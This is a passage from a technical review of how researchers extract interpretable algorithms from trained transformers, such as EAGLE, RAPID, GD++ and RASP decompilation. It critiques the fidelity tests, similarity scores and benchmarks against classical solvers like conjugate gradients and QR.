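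For single layers, averaging the trained and hand-built weights gave the same error as either set alone. Averaging also worked for networks that repeat one layer, with GD++ as the hand-built method. With five separate layers, it worked for only some training runs. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that constants in different layers compensate for each other, which their correction ignores. A failed average is therefore weak evidence that two algorithms differ, because averaging can also fail when the weights differ in ways that don't affect the computation and haven't been corrected for.

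*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* applies a similar test to its compressed networks. Von Oswald and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from their block-diagonal means, then retrained the network from the same initial conditions. During this second run, they repeatedly averaged the current weights with the compressed ones, in equal parts, and measured the averaged network's test error. By the end, the averaged network was almost as accurate as the trained one.

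This version of the test is weaker because the compressed weights come from the trained ones. If a trained matrix is K + E, where K is its compressed form and E is everything the compression discards, averaging the two matrices gives K + E/2, so the test only halves E. Deleting E entirely had barely changed the error, so it is unsurprising that halving it did no harm. Success in the earlier test was more informative because the gradient descent weights came from theory. Averaging the compressed weights from one training run with the full weights from another could make the test stronger.

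Because the compressed formula didn't match their theory, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple readouts of a layer's state. One set predicted the next value in the sequence. Another predicted the preconditioned input, which is the current input multiplied by the approximate inverse that their proposed method computes. Both sets were more accurate in deeper layers. The first result is weak evidence because almost any solver makes the answer easier to read off in later layers. The second is more specific, but a probe can find a quantity that the network never uses.

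Their comparison with a rival explanation is more convincing. In that explanation, the network works like an induction head, a circuit that finds past inputs similar to the present one and averages what came after them. Such averaging gets much worse as the number of input dimensions grows, even when the number of examples grows in proportion, while regularised least squares is hardly affected. Retrieving the best match also requires a strongly nonlinear softmax, whereas their own method requires an almost linear one. In high dimensions, they could replace any attention layer after the first with a linear one with little loss of performance, which counts against the induction-head explanation for those layers.

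### Matches that come from the measure

A similarity score can be high for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed this for a claim by Dai and colleagues, who had argued that learning from examples in a prompt changes a language model's internal states much as fine-tuning on those examples by gradient descent would.

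Dai and colleagues' main score is the cosine of the angle between two changes in an attention layer's output, one from adding the examples to the prompt and the other from fine-tuning. They rescaled each output to length one before subtracting. Deutch and colleagues worked out how this rescaling affects the score for pure noise. Suppose we separately add two unrelated random vectors to the original output z, each with three times the squared length of z. The cosine between the two changes should be near 0, but the rescaling makes it 1/4 because both changes now contain the same negative multiple of z. Still longer random vectors bring the score close to 1/2.

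Removing the rescaling lowered the average score over six language tasks from 0.187 to 0.102. Even the remaining score means little, because a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples, scored about the same. On the five tasks with results for both, the trained model averaged 0.086 and the untrained one 0.088.

On a second score, which compares changes in the attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. The paper's general statement that untrained models do at least as well is therefore too strong for this score.

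Deutch and colleagues also noticed a mismatch in the order of computation. Fine-tuning adjusts an early layer using gradients from later layers, while a model reading a prompt can use only what earlier layers have produced. They devised a form of gradient descent that updates each layer separately. It raised the cosine for layer outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and the cosine for changes in attention from 0.267 to 0.336. But it lowered the attention score that Dai and colleagues had used, which compares the attention weights themselves, from 0.435 to 0.283, so which form of gradient descent appears to match the model better depends on the score.

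None of this refutes the results for small regression networks, as Deutch and colleagues say. In those studies, gradient descent adjusts a small linear model of the data in the input, not the weights of the transformer. The controls that Deutch and colleagues used are still worth copying, because a similarity score is hard to interpret without the scores that random changes and an untrained network would get.

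### Matching the number of steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues identified the method differently in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style softmax network on regression problems with 20 features and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a separate readout for each layer to get its prediction. For each layer, they looked for the number of steps at which a known algorithm's errors pointed most nearly in the same direction as the layer's.

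Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method for inverting a matrix. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. The researchers also tried inputs whose covariance matrix had a condition number of 100, with new axes for every problem. The network still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on well-conditioned data, while gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps to converge.

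The main evidence for this argument is how fast the matching number of steps grows. The similarity scores add little. With fewer than 20 examples, a problem with 20 unknowns has infinitely many solutions, and all methods that end at the smallest one make the same unavoidable errors. Those errors dominate the comparison, so gradient descent scored about as well as Newton's method in the later layers.

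This kind of growth measures how fast an algorithm converges, and different algorithms can converge equally fast. The network matched BFGS, another fast method, just as well, so the study claims only that the network runs some second-order method. EAGLE would also pass this test. Each Newton iteration doubles the degree of the polynomial that describes the remaining error, and each EAGLE layer roughly triples it, so one EAGLE layer should match about 1.6 Newton iterations.

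The study also proves that a transformer can run Newton's method exactly, but the trained network evidently does something else. The construction needs eight layers for setup and readout, plus one for each iteration. With 12 layers it would complete four iterations, far fewer than the 21 the trained network matched.

The dispute over first-order and second-order methods has since weakened considerably. Vladymyrov and colleagues showed in 2024 that GD++ reaches a second-order rate, and Fu and colleagues added a note that this supports their claim. The EAGLE weights settle how gradient steps can reach second-order speed in the linear networks. The question is still open for GPT-2-type networks, because many possible rules are consistent with the same count of matching steps.

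### What an architecture can run and what training produces

Proofs that a transformer can run a given algorithm are common, but they don't show that a trained network of the same design runs it. Work on clustering gives a clear example of one that doesn't. The k-means task is to place k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

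Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms*, set a transformer's weights by hand so that each layer performs one iteration of Lloyd's algorithm. Every point carries k extra numbers that record its cluster. One attention operation finds the nearest centre and writes the new assignment, and another subtracts the old assignment. A similar pair of operations then replaces the centres. All the weight matrices are diagonal, with entries of 0, 1 and −1. The proof that the network matches the algorithm assumes an infinitely sharp softmax, which puts all its weight on the nearest centre. With a very sharp but finite softmax, the network still followed the algorithm through all ten layers of a test with five clusters.

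Clarkson and colleagues then trained the same architecture on data and reported at ICML 2026 that the trained network finds better clusters than Lloyd's algorithm. Final error is the weakest check, but here it is enough to rule out Lloyd's algorithm, the obvious candidate for what the network computes.

An example, not from the study, shows how a network can do better than Lloyd's algorithm. Suppose the points are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the starting centres are 0 and 1. One step of Lloyd's algorithm leaves the first centre at 0 and moves the second to 7.33, the average of 1, 10 and 11. The total squared distance is then 21.6. A step that overshot the average and put the second centre at 10 would reduce the total to 2. Training that rewards good clusters after a fixed number of layers therefore does not inherently favour moving centres to the average.

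A follow-up paper, *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster* (Park, Clarkson and colleagues, 2026), replaces the k numbers that record a point's cluster with a binary code, so six clusters need three numbers instead of six. Both designs can run Lloyd's algorithm exactly, and after enough training both reach the same performance. But their states have different formats, so one can't compare them entry by entry. The same would be true of a network and any rule that stores its intermediate results differently.

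Hand-built networks are also useful for testing the checks. A fidelity test should accept Lloyd's algorithm for the hand-built network and reject it for the trained one. If the test accepts the algorithm for both, it is too weak to support an extracted rule.

### A checklist

For a network like those in the EAGLE study, a thorough comparison would include the following steps:

1. Fix the rule and all its constants before testing, and replace every layer at the same time.
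2. Report the relative difference for each block after each layer, with the median and the worst case as well as the mean.
3. Put at least two rival algorithms through the same tests, with as many tuned constants as the rule has. One should be a standard method such as gradient descent, and the other a close variant of the rule.
4. Rescale the inputs to between half and twice their usual norm, and check that the network and the rule with frozen constants start to fail at the same point.
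5. Vary the condition number while holding ‖A‖ fixed, for example from 10 to 100,000, so that the two effects stay separate.
6. Add noise at levels that did not occur in training.
7. Read the rule from some training runs and test it on others. If the constants have to be refitted for each run, report the results before and after refitting.
8. Include an untrained network, and a network built by hand to run the rule, as controls.

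## Turning the rule into a solver that runs without the network

An extracted rule describes a trained network, which has a fixed number of layers and uses constants tuned to its training data. To use the rule on other problems, someone has to decide how to set the constants for each new input and when to stop iterating. Benchmarks of the resulting solver therefore test these human choices as well as the network's method.

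Lutz and colleagues took EAGLE's four block formulas and the sketch from the trained weights. They then idealised the constants, replacing the trained values of about 1 and 1.9 with 1/3 and 1, and the largest norm in a batch with each input's own norm. They designed the remaining parts themselves. They estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by AAᵀ until it lines up with the strongest direction, and suggest stopping when D barely changes between steps. In the sketched version, they draw a new sketch at every step.

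### EAGLE against standard solvers

The main competing method is conjugate gradient, which Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952. It solves systems Gx = b in which G is symmetric positive definite, meaning that its eigenvalues are all positive. Each step multiplies G by one vector and then finds the best answer reachable along the directions tried so far. The number of steps grows with the square root of G's condition number. Lutz and colleagues applied the method to the normal equations, where G = AAᵀ has condition number κ², so the number of steps can grow in proportion to κ.

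The tests used 240 × 240 blocks A with condition numbers κ between 100 and 100,000 and a target error of 10⁻²⁰. At κ = 10,000, EAGLE needed about one hundredth as many iterations as conjugate gradients.

But each EAGLE iteration performs two multiplications of full n × n matrices, which take about 4n³ arithmetic operations. A conjugate gradient step on this task multiplies AAᵀ by two vectors, which takes about 4n² operations, or 240 times fewer. EAGLE therefore does more than twice as much arithmetic in total, even though it needs a hundred times fewer iterations.

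The table extends this estimate to two other methods, for n = 240 and κ = 10⁴. Its operation counts are calculated from the formulas, not measured in the EAGLE study.

| Method | Steps | Operations per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 28 | 4n³ | 112n³ |
| Newton–Schulz inversion of AAᵀ | 33 | 4n³ | 132n³ |
| Conjugate gradients | about 2,800 | n³/60 | about 47n³ |
| QR factorisation | 1 | 1.3n³ | 1.3n³ |

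The last row is QR, a direct method that factors A into an orthogonal and a triangular matrix and solves the system in one pass. Lutz and colleagues write that EAGLE matches QR up to a logarithmic factor. That is true of how the amount of computation grows, but here the factor is more than 80. Numerical analysts have long known this drawback. *Hierarchical Matrix Approximations of Hessians Arising in Inverse Problems Governed by PDEs* (2020) explains that iterative inversion never became very popular because each iteration needs two full matrix products.

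An algorithm that needs more operations can still run faster, because modern chips perform far more operations per second when multiplying two matrices than when multiplying a matrix by a vector. EAGLE may therefore run faster than conjugate gradients despite needing more operations. The classical Newton–Schulz iteration is still useful for the same reason. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) reconsiders it for small triangular matrices, where about 2 log n iterations are typically enough.

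The choice of competing methods also makes EAGLE look better. The benchmarks leave out Newton–Schulz inversion, which takes the same computation per step and nearly the same number of steps. Conjugate gradients would finish a problem of this size in at most 240 steps in exact arithmetic, so a count in the thousands largely reflects rounding errors, which squaring κ makes worse. When A had low rank, Lutz and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 to gradient descent for stability, though it wouldn't have needed one if it had started from zero. With the penalty, gradient descent converges to a different answer from the Nyström estimate, so it can't reach a tiny error however long it runs.

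Lutz and colleagues say they haven't tested numerical stability for κ above 10⁸. There is reason to expect problems there, because the condition number of AAᵀ then exceeds 10¹⁶, which is about the limit of double-precision arithmetic. QR avoids this by working on A directly.

### Several machines, and sketches

EAGLE is more useful when communication is the bottleneck. On matrices with d = n = 1,000, it reached an error of 0.01 within 15 iterations on one, three, five or eight machines. Gradient descent, which sends about as much data per round, needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds. EAGLE's iteration count grew in proportion to 1/α, where α is the diversity index, as the theorem predicts.

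Lutz and colleagues put α close to 1 in the test with up to eight machines. If the machines share the 1,000 columns, their definition limits α to at most 1/8 for eight machines, so either the setup or the value must differ from the description.

They left out conjugate gradients here because they mistakenly thought it would require the machines to share all their data. Each machine can multiply the current search direction by its own part of AAᵀ and send only the result, which is as small as the gradient that gradient descent sends. Conjugate gradients is therefore a fair baseline, and harder to beat than gradient descent.

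A hybrid version stops updating A and B once each machine's data are well-conditioned, then runs ordinary gradient descent on the improved data. It takes the same number of iterations, but the later ones need much less computation. The hybrid was designed by hand, since no trained network showed this behaviour.

For the sketched version, the reported time per iteration was 21, 16, 7 and 5 milliseconds with sketches of 240, 120, 60 and 30 columns, and the number of iterations grew in proportion to 240 divided by the sketch size. Going from 240 to 120 columns therefore doubles the iterations but cuts the time per iteration by only about a quarter. By these figures, the three smaller sketches take about 1.5, 1.3 and 1.9 times as long in total as the full version. Sketching still makes sense if the solver can access only a few columns at a time. In that setting, EAGLE took less time than stochastic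 gradient descent when the sketch had at least a quarter of the columns.

### What the softmax network does to a linear system

In November 2026, Lutz and colleagues went further with RAPID. They searched a softmax network for an operation that could be useful by itself, then built a new algorithm around it.

Each training problem is a system Xw = y, with a 15 × 15 Gaussian matrix X and a hidden vector w. The network receives X, y and a query row q, and has to predict q·w. The state is a 16 × 16 table with y as its last column and q as its last row. The networks used for the extraction have 30 layers with one attention head each. The researchers trained ten such networks, each for 30,001 steps on batches of 8,192 new systems, or about 246 million systems per network.

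Around every layer, they applied the symmetry intervention with two random rotations, one of the columns and one, called U, of the 15 equations. Two constants then describe each layer, g from W_QK and a from W_VP. Writing G for XXᵀ, the table of dot products between equations, a layer computes

K = softmax(g UGUᵀ)

C = I + a UᵀKU

X ← CX, y ← Cy, and therefore G ← CGCᵀ.

The column rotations cancel, but U remains because the softmax gives different results in different coordinates. In the classification study, the researchers could leave out the shuffling after training, but here the random rotations they supplied are part of the computation.

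Since W_VP treats features and labels alike, each layer applies the same row operations to X and y. If Xw = y holds before a layer, it holds afterwards with the same w.

The prediction arises as in EAGLE, with the query q taking the place of C. Each layer adds a combination of the other rows to the query row, so if the layers shrink q to zero, the entry beside it ends up as the negative of the correct answer.

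Replacing the weights with two constants per layer preserves the conditioning as well as the predictions. In both the original and the simplified networks, the median condition number of G fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, which corresponds to a fall from about 55 to about 3 for X. The condition number rose again in some layers, particularly near the end, which is unsurprising because the training loss depends only on the final prediction.

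About 80% of layers follow the sign rule described earlier, which requires g and a to have opposite signs. Training may favour this because both combinations shorten the query. If g is negative and a is positive, the layer adds mostly rows that point away from the query, and if g is positive and a is negative, it subtracts mostly the rows most like the query. The same operation applied to the rows of X weakens the overlaps between them.

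The researchers also compared errors on shared test problems. At depth 30, the errors of two groups of trained networks had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with the errors of gradient descent and of conjugate gradients. This is good evidence that separate training runs arrive at similar methods. It is weaker evidence about conjugate gradients, which the researchers ran for 30 steps on systems with 15 unknowns. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients finishes after 15 steps, so most of its remaining error should be rounding, which there is no reason to expect a network to reproduce. Comparing the networks' errors with those of the extracted rule would have been more useful.

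### From attention to RAPID

RAPID improves the conditioning of any symmetric positive definite matrix G, so that conjugate gradients can solve Gx = b in fewer steps. Such a method is called a preconditioner. Little of the network survives in it unchanged:

| In the trained network | In RAPID |
|---|---|
| G is XXᵀ for a random 15 × 15 system | G is any symmetric positive definite matrix |
| Dense random rotations, undone after each layer | Random signs and a Walsh–Hadamard transform, never undone |
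| Softmax weights on all rows, including the row itself | One other row, chosen by the smallest entry |
| Trained g and a, with most values of a close to 1 | A formula for a much smaller step |
| 30 layers | As many steps as the user wants |

The Walsh–Hadamard matrix H is a rotation whose entries all equal 1/√d or −1/√d. Applying it to a vector of d numbers takes about d log₂ d additions and subtractions, whereas a general rotation takes about d² multiplications. The row choice is the limit of the softmax as g goes to negative infinity, where all the weight goes to the smallest score in the row. Lutz and colleagues exclude the diagonal so that each row is corrected by a different row.

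One step of RAPID does the following:

1. Draw a diagonal matrix S of random signs and compute HSGSH, which has the same eigenvalues as G.
2. In each row, find the smallest off-diagonal entry. Let R be the matrix with a 1 at each of these positions and zeros elsewhere.
3. Let m be the largest number of rows that chose the same column, and set α = 10/√(m d ln d).
4. With C = I + αR, replace G by C(HSGSH)Cᵀ.
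5. Multiply the running record P of all changes by CHS.

After any number of steps, the current matrix equals PG₀Pᵀ, where G₀ is the original matrix, so the user can stop there, solve the easier system and convert its solution back with Pᵀ. For d = 1,024 and m = 9, α is about 0.04, while most trained values of a are close to 1.

### One update by hand

Take the diagonal matrix G with entries 1, 9, 1 and 1, so κ = 9. The random signs have no effect on a diagonal matrix, and the transform gives

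```
[  3  -2   2  -2 ]
[ -2   3  -2   2 ]
[  2  -2   3  -2 ]
[ -2   2  -2   3 ]
```

The smallest entry in every row is −2, and it occurs twice. If each row takes the first one, rows 1 and 3 choose column 2, and rows 2 and 4 choose column 1. With α = 0.1, the step adds a tenth of row 2 to rows 1 and 3 and a tenth of row 1 to rows 2 and 4, and then does the same with the columns. The result is

```
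[  2.63  -1.42   1.63  -1.52 ]
[ -1.42   2.63  -1.52   1.63 ]
[  1.63  -1.52   2.63  -1.62 ]
[ -1.52   1.63  -1.62   2.63 ]
```

Its eigenvalues are 7.30, 1.26, 1.00 and 0.96, so κ has fallen from 9 to 7.6.

Lutz and colleagues explain the effect for a matrix like this one, with a single eigenvalue λ that differs from 1. To first order, adding α times row j to row i changes λ by 2αλ/(λ − 1) times the entry at (i, j). Here each of the four corrections changes λ by −0.45, so the predicted value is 7.2. If λ is below 1, correcting a negative entry raises it by the same formula, so the correction moves λ towards 1 from either side.

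The mixing is essential because the corrections depend on the off-diagonal entries, which are all zero in the original matrix. Even with mixing, the same step raises κ from 9 to about 14 if the 9 comes first instead of second, because every off-diagonal entry after the transform is then +2. RAPID relies on later steps, with new random signs, to offset such increases.

### Results and theorem

The researchers tested RAPID on four families of synthetic matrices. All had d = 1,024 and κ = 10⁴, but the families differed in how the eigenvalues were spread between the smallest and the largest. They also used 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a public collection of matrices from real applications. Before each run, they rescaled the matrix to make its diagonal entries equal. The table gives averages.

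| Matrices | κ at the start | After 10 steps | After 100 | After 500 | Conjugate gradient steps, before and after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 10,155 | 10,403 | 2,747 | 4.9 | 319 → 10 |
| Linear | 10,008 | 9,343 | 1,858 | 4.8 | 128 → 10 |
| Logarithmic | 9,979 | 7,430 | 1,316 | 6.1 | 373 → 18 |
| Power-law | 10,011 | 8,940 | 2,217 | 4.9 | 333 → 10 |
| SuiteSparse | 94,992 | 82,688 | 35,443 | 4,600 | 266 → 41 |

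The Chebyshev family got slightly worse in the first ten steps, but all 31 SuiteSparse matrices improved at every number of steps tested. The researchers checked the solver only every ten steps and required a relative error of 0.002, so a step count of "10" means the solver reached that modest accuracy in ten steps or fewer.

They compared RAPID with randomised Nyström preconditioning, which builds a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Nyström did very well on the logarithmic family but much worse on the Chebyshev and linear ones, even with large sketches. RAPID's performance depends less on how the eigenvalues are spread.

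The theorem covers an idealised variant that uses uniformly random rotations and lets each row choose only within a small block of columns. From any starting matrix, this variant reaches a fixed target condition number in an expected number of steps of order d log d · log κ. The proof tracks a smooth substitute for log κ. On average, a step of size α lowers this quantity by an amount proportional to α/√d, while side effects raise it in proportion to α². The best α is therefore proportional to 1/√d and, apart from logarithmic factors, lowers the quantity by about 1/d per step.

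In practice, the idealised variant performs much worse than the practical version because of its blocks. With d = 2,048 and blocks of eight, 500 steps of the idealised variant reduced the condition number κ by 27% to 55%, while the practical version reduced it by about 99%. The rotations made little difference, since they and the Walsh–Hadamard transform gave final condition numbers within about 0.5% of each other. The practical version still has no convergence proof.

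### Is it faster?

Lutz and colleagues leave running time as an open question. They note that a RAPID step takes as much computation as a conjugate gradient step, up to a logarithmic factor, but can be slower in practice because chip makers have heavily optimised matrix–vector products.

A rough operation count suggests that the factor matters. At d = 1,024, the transforms and corrections take about 39d² operations per step, compared with 2d² for a conjugate gradient step. On the Chebyshev family, 200 RAPID steps save about 240 conjugate gradient steps but take as much arithmetic as nearly 4,000 of them. They would reduce the total arithmetic only for someone solving at least about 17 systems with the same matrix.

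Someone with that many systems would usually factor the matrix instead. Cholesky factorisation, the standard direct method for symmetric positive definite matrices, takes about d³/3 operations, roughly the same number as nine RAPID steps at this size. After ten steps, RAPID had made very little progress on any of the synthetic families, so Cholesky looks clearly better for a dense matrix that fits in memory.

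Most entries in the SuiteSparse matrices are zero, so each conjugate gradient step takes little computation, but mixing fills in the zeros. The study treats all of these matrices as dense and doesn't run incomplete Cholesky or multigrid, two established preconditioners that exploit sparsity. Its results show that the method improves conditioning on a wide range of matrices, but don't yet show a practical reason to use it.

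### Discovery or rediscovery?

In this literature, "discovery" often means only that a network arrived at a method its training didn't contain, whether or not the method is new to mathematics. Cai and Cao use the word this way for the heavy-ball method, which is decades old.

EAGLE is mostly not new, although Lutz and colleagues say in their abstract that the transformer "implicitly discovers a unified, resource-adaptive iterative solver". Its conditioning loop is an iteration known since around 1970 and closely related to the one Schulz published in 1933 for inverting matrices. With a single missing number, the full update is GD++ from 2023. The convergence rate isn't new either. *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* proved it for GD++ in 2024, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* gives a rate of the same form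 for Newton's method. The new parts are the extension to several outputs, machines and sketches, and the theorems about them.

The rediscovery is still informative because these networks were trained only on numbers, so unlike a language model, they can't have learned the method from a textbook. They still learned a relative of Newton–Schulz, which suggests that such iterations are a natural choice when a method can only add and multiply and has few steps.

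RAPID has a better claim to novelty, but two papers from November 2024 come close to its central idea, and its reference list includes neither. In *Kaczmarz Kac Walk*, Steinerberger (2024) starts with a linear system whose rows all have length one and picks two rows at random. He subtracts from one row its component along the other, rescales it to length one, and applies the same operations to the right-hand side. The solution stays the same, and the conditioning tends to improve. For the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), one step turns the second into (0, 1), and the condition number κ falls from 2 to 1. For an n × n matrix, his calculations suggest that the small singular values grow by a factor of e about every n² steps.

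Detherage and Shah (2024), in *A Kaczmarz-Inspired Method for Orthogonalization*, arrived at the same procedure independently and proved that it converges. They also pointed out that one can stop it early, run many corrections in parallel and use the result as a preconditioner. Lutz and colleagues present all three as strengths of RAPID.

The two methods even need similar amounts of work. A RAPID step corrects d rows at once, so the theorem's d log d steps for each factor of e in κ amount to about d² log d row corrections, close to Steinerberger's n². RAPID differs in that it mixes the coordinates before every step, chooses the most negative overlap instead of a random pair, and makes small corrections instead of removing the overlap completely. Detherage and Shah conjectured a bound of about n² log κ for their procedure, but their proof implies only n³ log κ. The new theorem for idealised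 RAPID comes within a logarithmic factor of the conjectured bound, though for a different procedure.

It is harder to say how much of RAPID the transformer contributed. The mixing came from the symmetry intervention, and the researchers chose the fast transform, the single entry per row and the step size. Training contributed the idea of adding to each row the rows that point away from it, with the same operation applied to both sides of the equation. One could measure this idea's contribution by keeping the mixing but replacing the row-minimum choice with Steinerberger's random pairs, using the same number of row corrections. If κ fell just as fast, the learned part would add little to what was known in 2024.

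## What to do when the weights do not simplify

EAGLE and RAPID both came from attention-only networks trained on highly symmetric data. A network with other components, or one trained on a less regular task, may have weights that a small set of constants cannot replace. Softmax alone does not prevent simplification, since the classification and RAPID networks both use it. How the procedure fails gives some indication of the cause.

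### Signs of failure and likely causes

Sometimes the error jumps as soon as you set the smallest weights to zero. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has columns by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose three features share two columns, as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, reading off the first gives −0.5 instead of 0, and other weights have to correct for this. Most weights then affect several features, so few are safe to delete. It can help to look at the singular vectors of the weight products instead of their entries, or to choose which weights to delete by their measured effect on the output instead of their size.

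Normalisation layers can also make the error jump. Layer normalisation subtracts each row's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every number in a row depends on all the others. If pruning removes a useless term that made up half of a row's variance, the rest of the row grows by 41%. Holding each divisor at its original value while pruning prevents this. One can then try replacing the divisors with a constant, but in a numerical network they may be part of the algorithm. For example, EAGLE has to divide by a norm. Linear attention can't do this, but a normalisation layer might provide a substitute.

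If pruning works but the remaining weights don't form separate clusters, the columns of the data may have different statistics. A good next test is to compare the weights with the data covariance. The clusters can also blur when several heads share one computation. In that case, one can simplify the sum over heads if the attention is linear, or retrain with fewer heads.

Feed-forward layers are harder to simplify because they pass each row separately through a nonlinear function, so the weights on either side no longer multiply together. The simplest remedy is to retrain without them. If the error stays the same, the smaller network is easier to study, though it may use a different method from the original. If the error rises, one can try approximating each feed-forward layer with a linear function, and then with a sum of functions of one variable.

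When training runs produce different weights, one should first check whether their predictions also differ on inputs outside the training range. If the predictions agree, the weights may differ because of something training leaves undetermined, such as the constant λ or a mixture of heads. If the predictions differ, the runs may have learned different algorithms, and one should extract each run separately instead of averaging.

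Each layer may also simplify without any combination of constants and measured quantities staying the same across layers. The layers may perform different operations, or the constants may multiply something that depends on the input. Retraining with one layer applied repeatedly tests whether a single set of constants is enough. Failure would not rule out a common rule, though. Under the norm rule, EAGLE's constants have to grow as A shrinks, but a repeated layer's constants are fixed.

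A mixture of algorithms can produce any of these signs, so the inputs should be grouped before the network is compared with a candidate rule. For example, half of the EAGLE matrices contain noise, so one could measure the rule's fidelity separately on noisy and clean matrices. If the rule fits only one group, it describes only part of what the network does.

Some networks have no general method to extract. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) could not recover short programs from networks that failed on inputs longer than those in training. Testing on larger inputs takes little effort and is worth doing first. The EAGLE networks accept matrices with more rows because their weights act only on columns. But extra rows increase ‖A‖, so the data needs rescaling to keep the norm in its usual range.

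### Training networks that are easier to read

If superposition is the problem, one option is to prevent it during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI researchers published in November 2025, describes how. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a feature over many columns.

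The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing all other parts of the model at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction loss.

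The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which quote comes next.

Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and deleting only the circuit made performance much worse. The deletion result is better evidence, because the search had already selected circuits that work without the rest of the model. Inputs designed to mislead the sparse bracket-counting model also misled dense models of similar ability. The models may therefore share a mechanism, although other ways of counting brackets might have the same weakness.

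Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two at each layer, but describe the results as preliminary.

Sparse training would probably make the computation-limited EAGLE networks easier to read. Any five directions suit their data equally well, so a sparsity constraint should favour five coordinate axes, which would turn a dense 18 × 18 block into five diagonal entries. But the result would look like a method for selecting columns and would hide that random directions work just as well.

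*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and changes the architecture. Its Discrete Transformer stores a list of separate numbers at each position. Every module appends its result to the list without changing existing entries, so features can't overlap. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and a feed-forward module usually combines just two numbers. At the start of training, a module reads a blend of all the available numbers. Lowering a temperature setting from 10 to 0.1 gradually turns the blend into a single choice.

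The extraction has three steps:

1. For each attention head, test whether it copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window.
2. For each feed-forward module, record its inputs and outputs, and fit a short formula to them with PySR, a program that searches for such formulas.
3. Start from the output and replace each variable with its formula until only the inputs remain.

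One of their tasks is to output 1 if two successive bits x and y differ and 0 if they are the same. The extracted program first computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

and then outputs −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y. Multiplying this out gives x + y − 2xy to within about 0.01 in each coefficient, and that formula is exactly right for bits. The values 0.41 and 3.57 mean nothing on their own, like α₁ and α₂ in a linear attention layer.

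The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. Accuracy was lowest on a task called "magnetic" (2%) and on division by three (67%). Unlike MIPS, the new method can also handle continuous quantities, and its typical error was below 0.01 on all five such tasks. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR can't express with its standard operators, so these success rates don't apply to algorithmic tasks in general.

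The architecture also influences which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, x and y, the network normally used a feed-forward module to compute y plus the positive part of x − y. When the researchers removed the feed-forward modules, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. Removing modules can help explore alternative algorithms, but the extracted program may differ from what an ordinary transformer does.

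A Discrete Transformer is also poorly suited to matrix algorithms. Each entry of AAᵀA in the EAGLE update is a sum of 324 products of three numbers, and computing it would require a very large network if each module can combine only two numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sums over many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Translating a transformer into a program

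Huang and colleagues' method works on ordinary small transformers with feed-forward layers and normalisation. It translates them into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation scores pairs of positions, another averages information using these scores, and a third applies a function at each position.

The translation first gives every path through the network its own variable. The input has two variables, the symbol at each position and the position itself. An attention head in the first layer can compare symbols with symbols, positions with positions, symbols with positions, or positions with symbols, so the translation gives it four tables of scores. The tables are easier to interpret than the original weights because their rows and columns are labelled by symbols or positions. The translation is exact if every normalisation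 layer can be replaced by a linear one. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so the program is usually far too long to read.

In the second stage, Huang and colleagues shorten the program. They attach a trainable gate to each connection and train the gates so that the program matches the network's output with as few open gates as possible. They also try to split each feed-forward layer into functions of one variable, and to replace the remaining tables and functions with standard ones, such as "select the previous position". On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the full translation had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network. Both shrank to the same three-line program, which counts the characters and outputs the most common one.

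Another program checks strings of opening and closing brackets nested at most four deep. Attention can only average, so the program works with the proportion of each symbol instead of its count. It uses the proportion of the start marker as the unit, because that marker occurs exactly once. After four opening brackets, 4/5 of the symbols are opening brackets and 1/5 is the marker. Opening brackets then exceed closing brackets by four units, so the program doesn't allow another opening bracket.

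Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of up to 150. They recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network generalised to the longer inputs, and for nine of 14 formal languages. They recovered none for the six tasks and languages on which no network generalised. Even when a network does generalise, recovery can fail because no linear function can replace its normalisation layers, as happened with brackets nested at most three deep, or because its feed-forward layers don't split.

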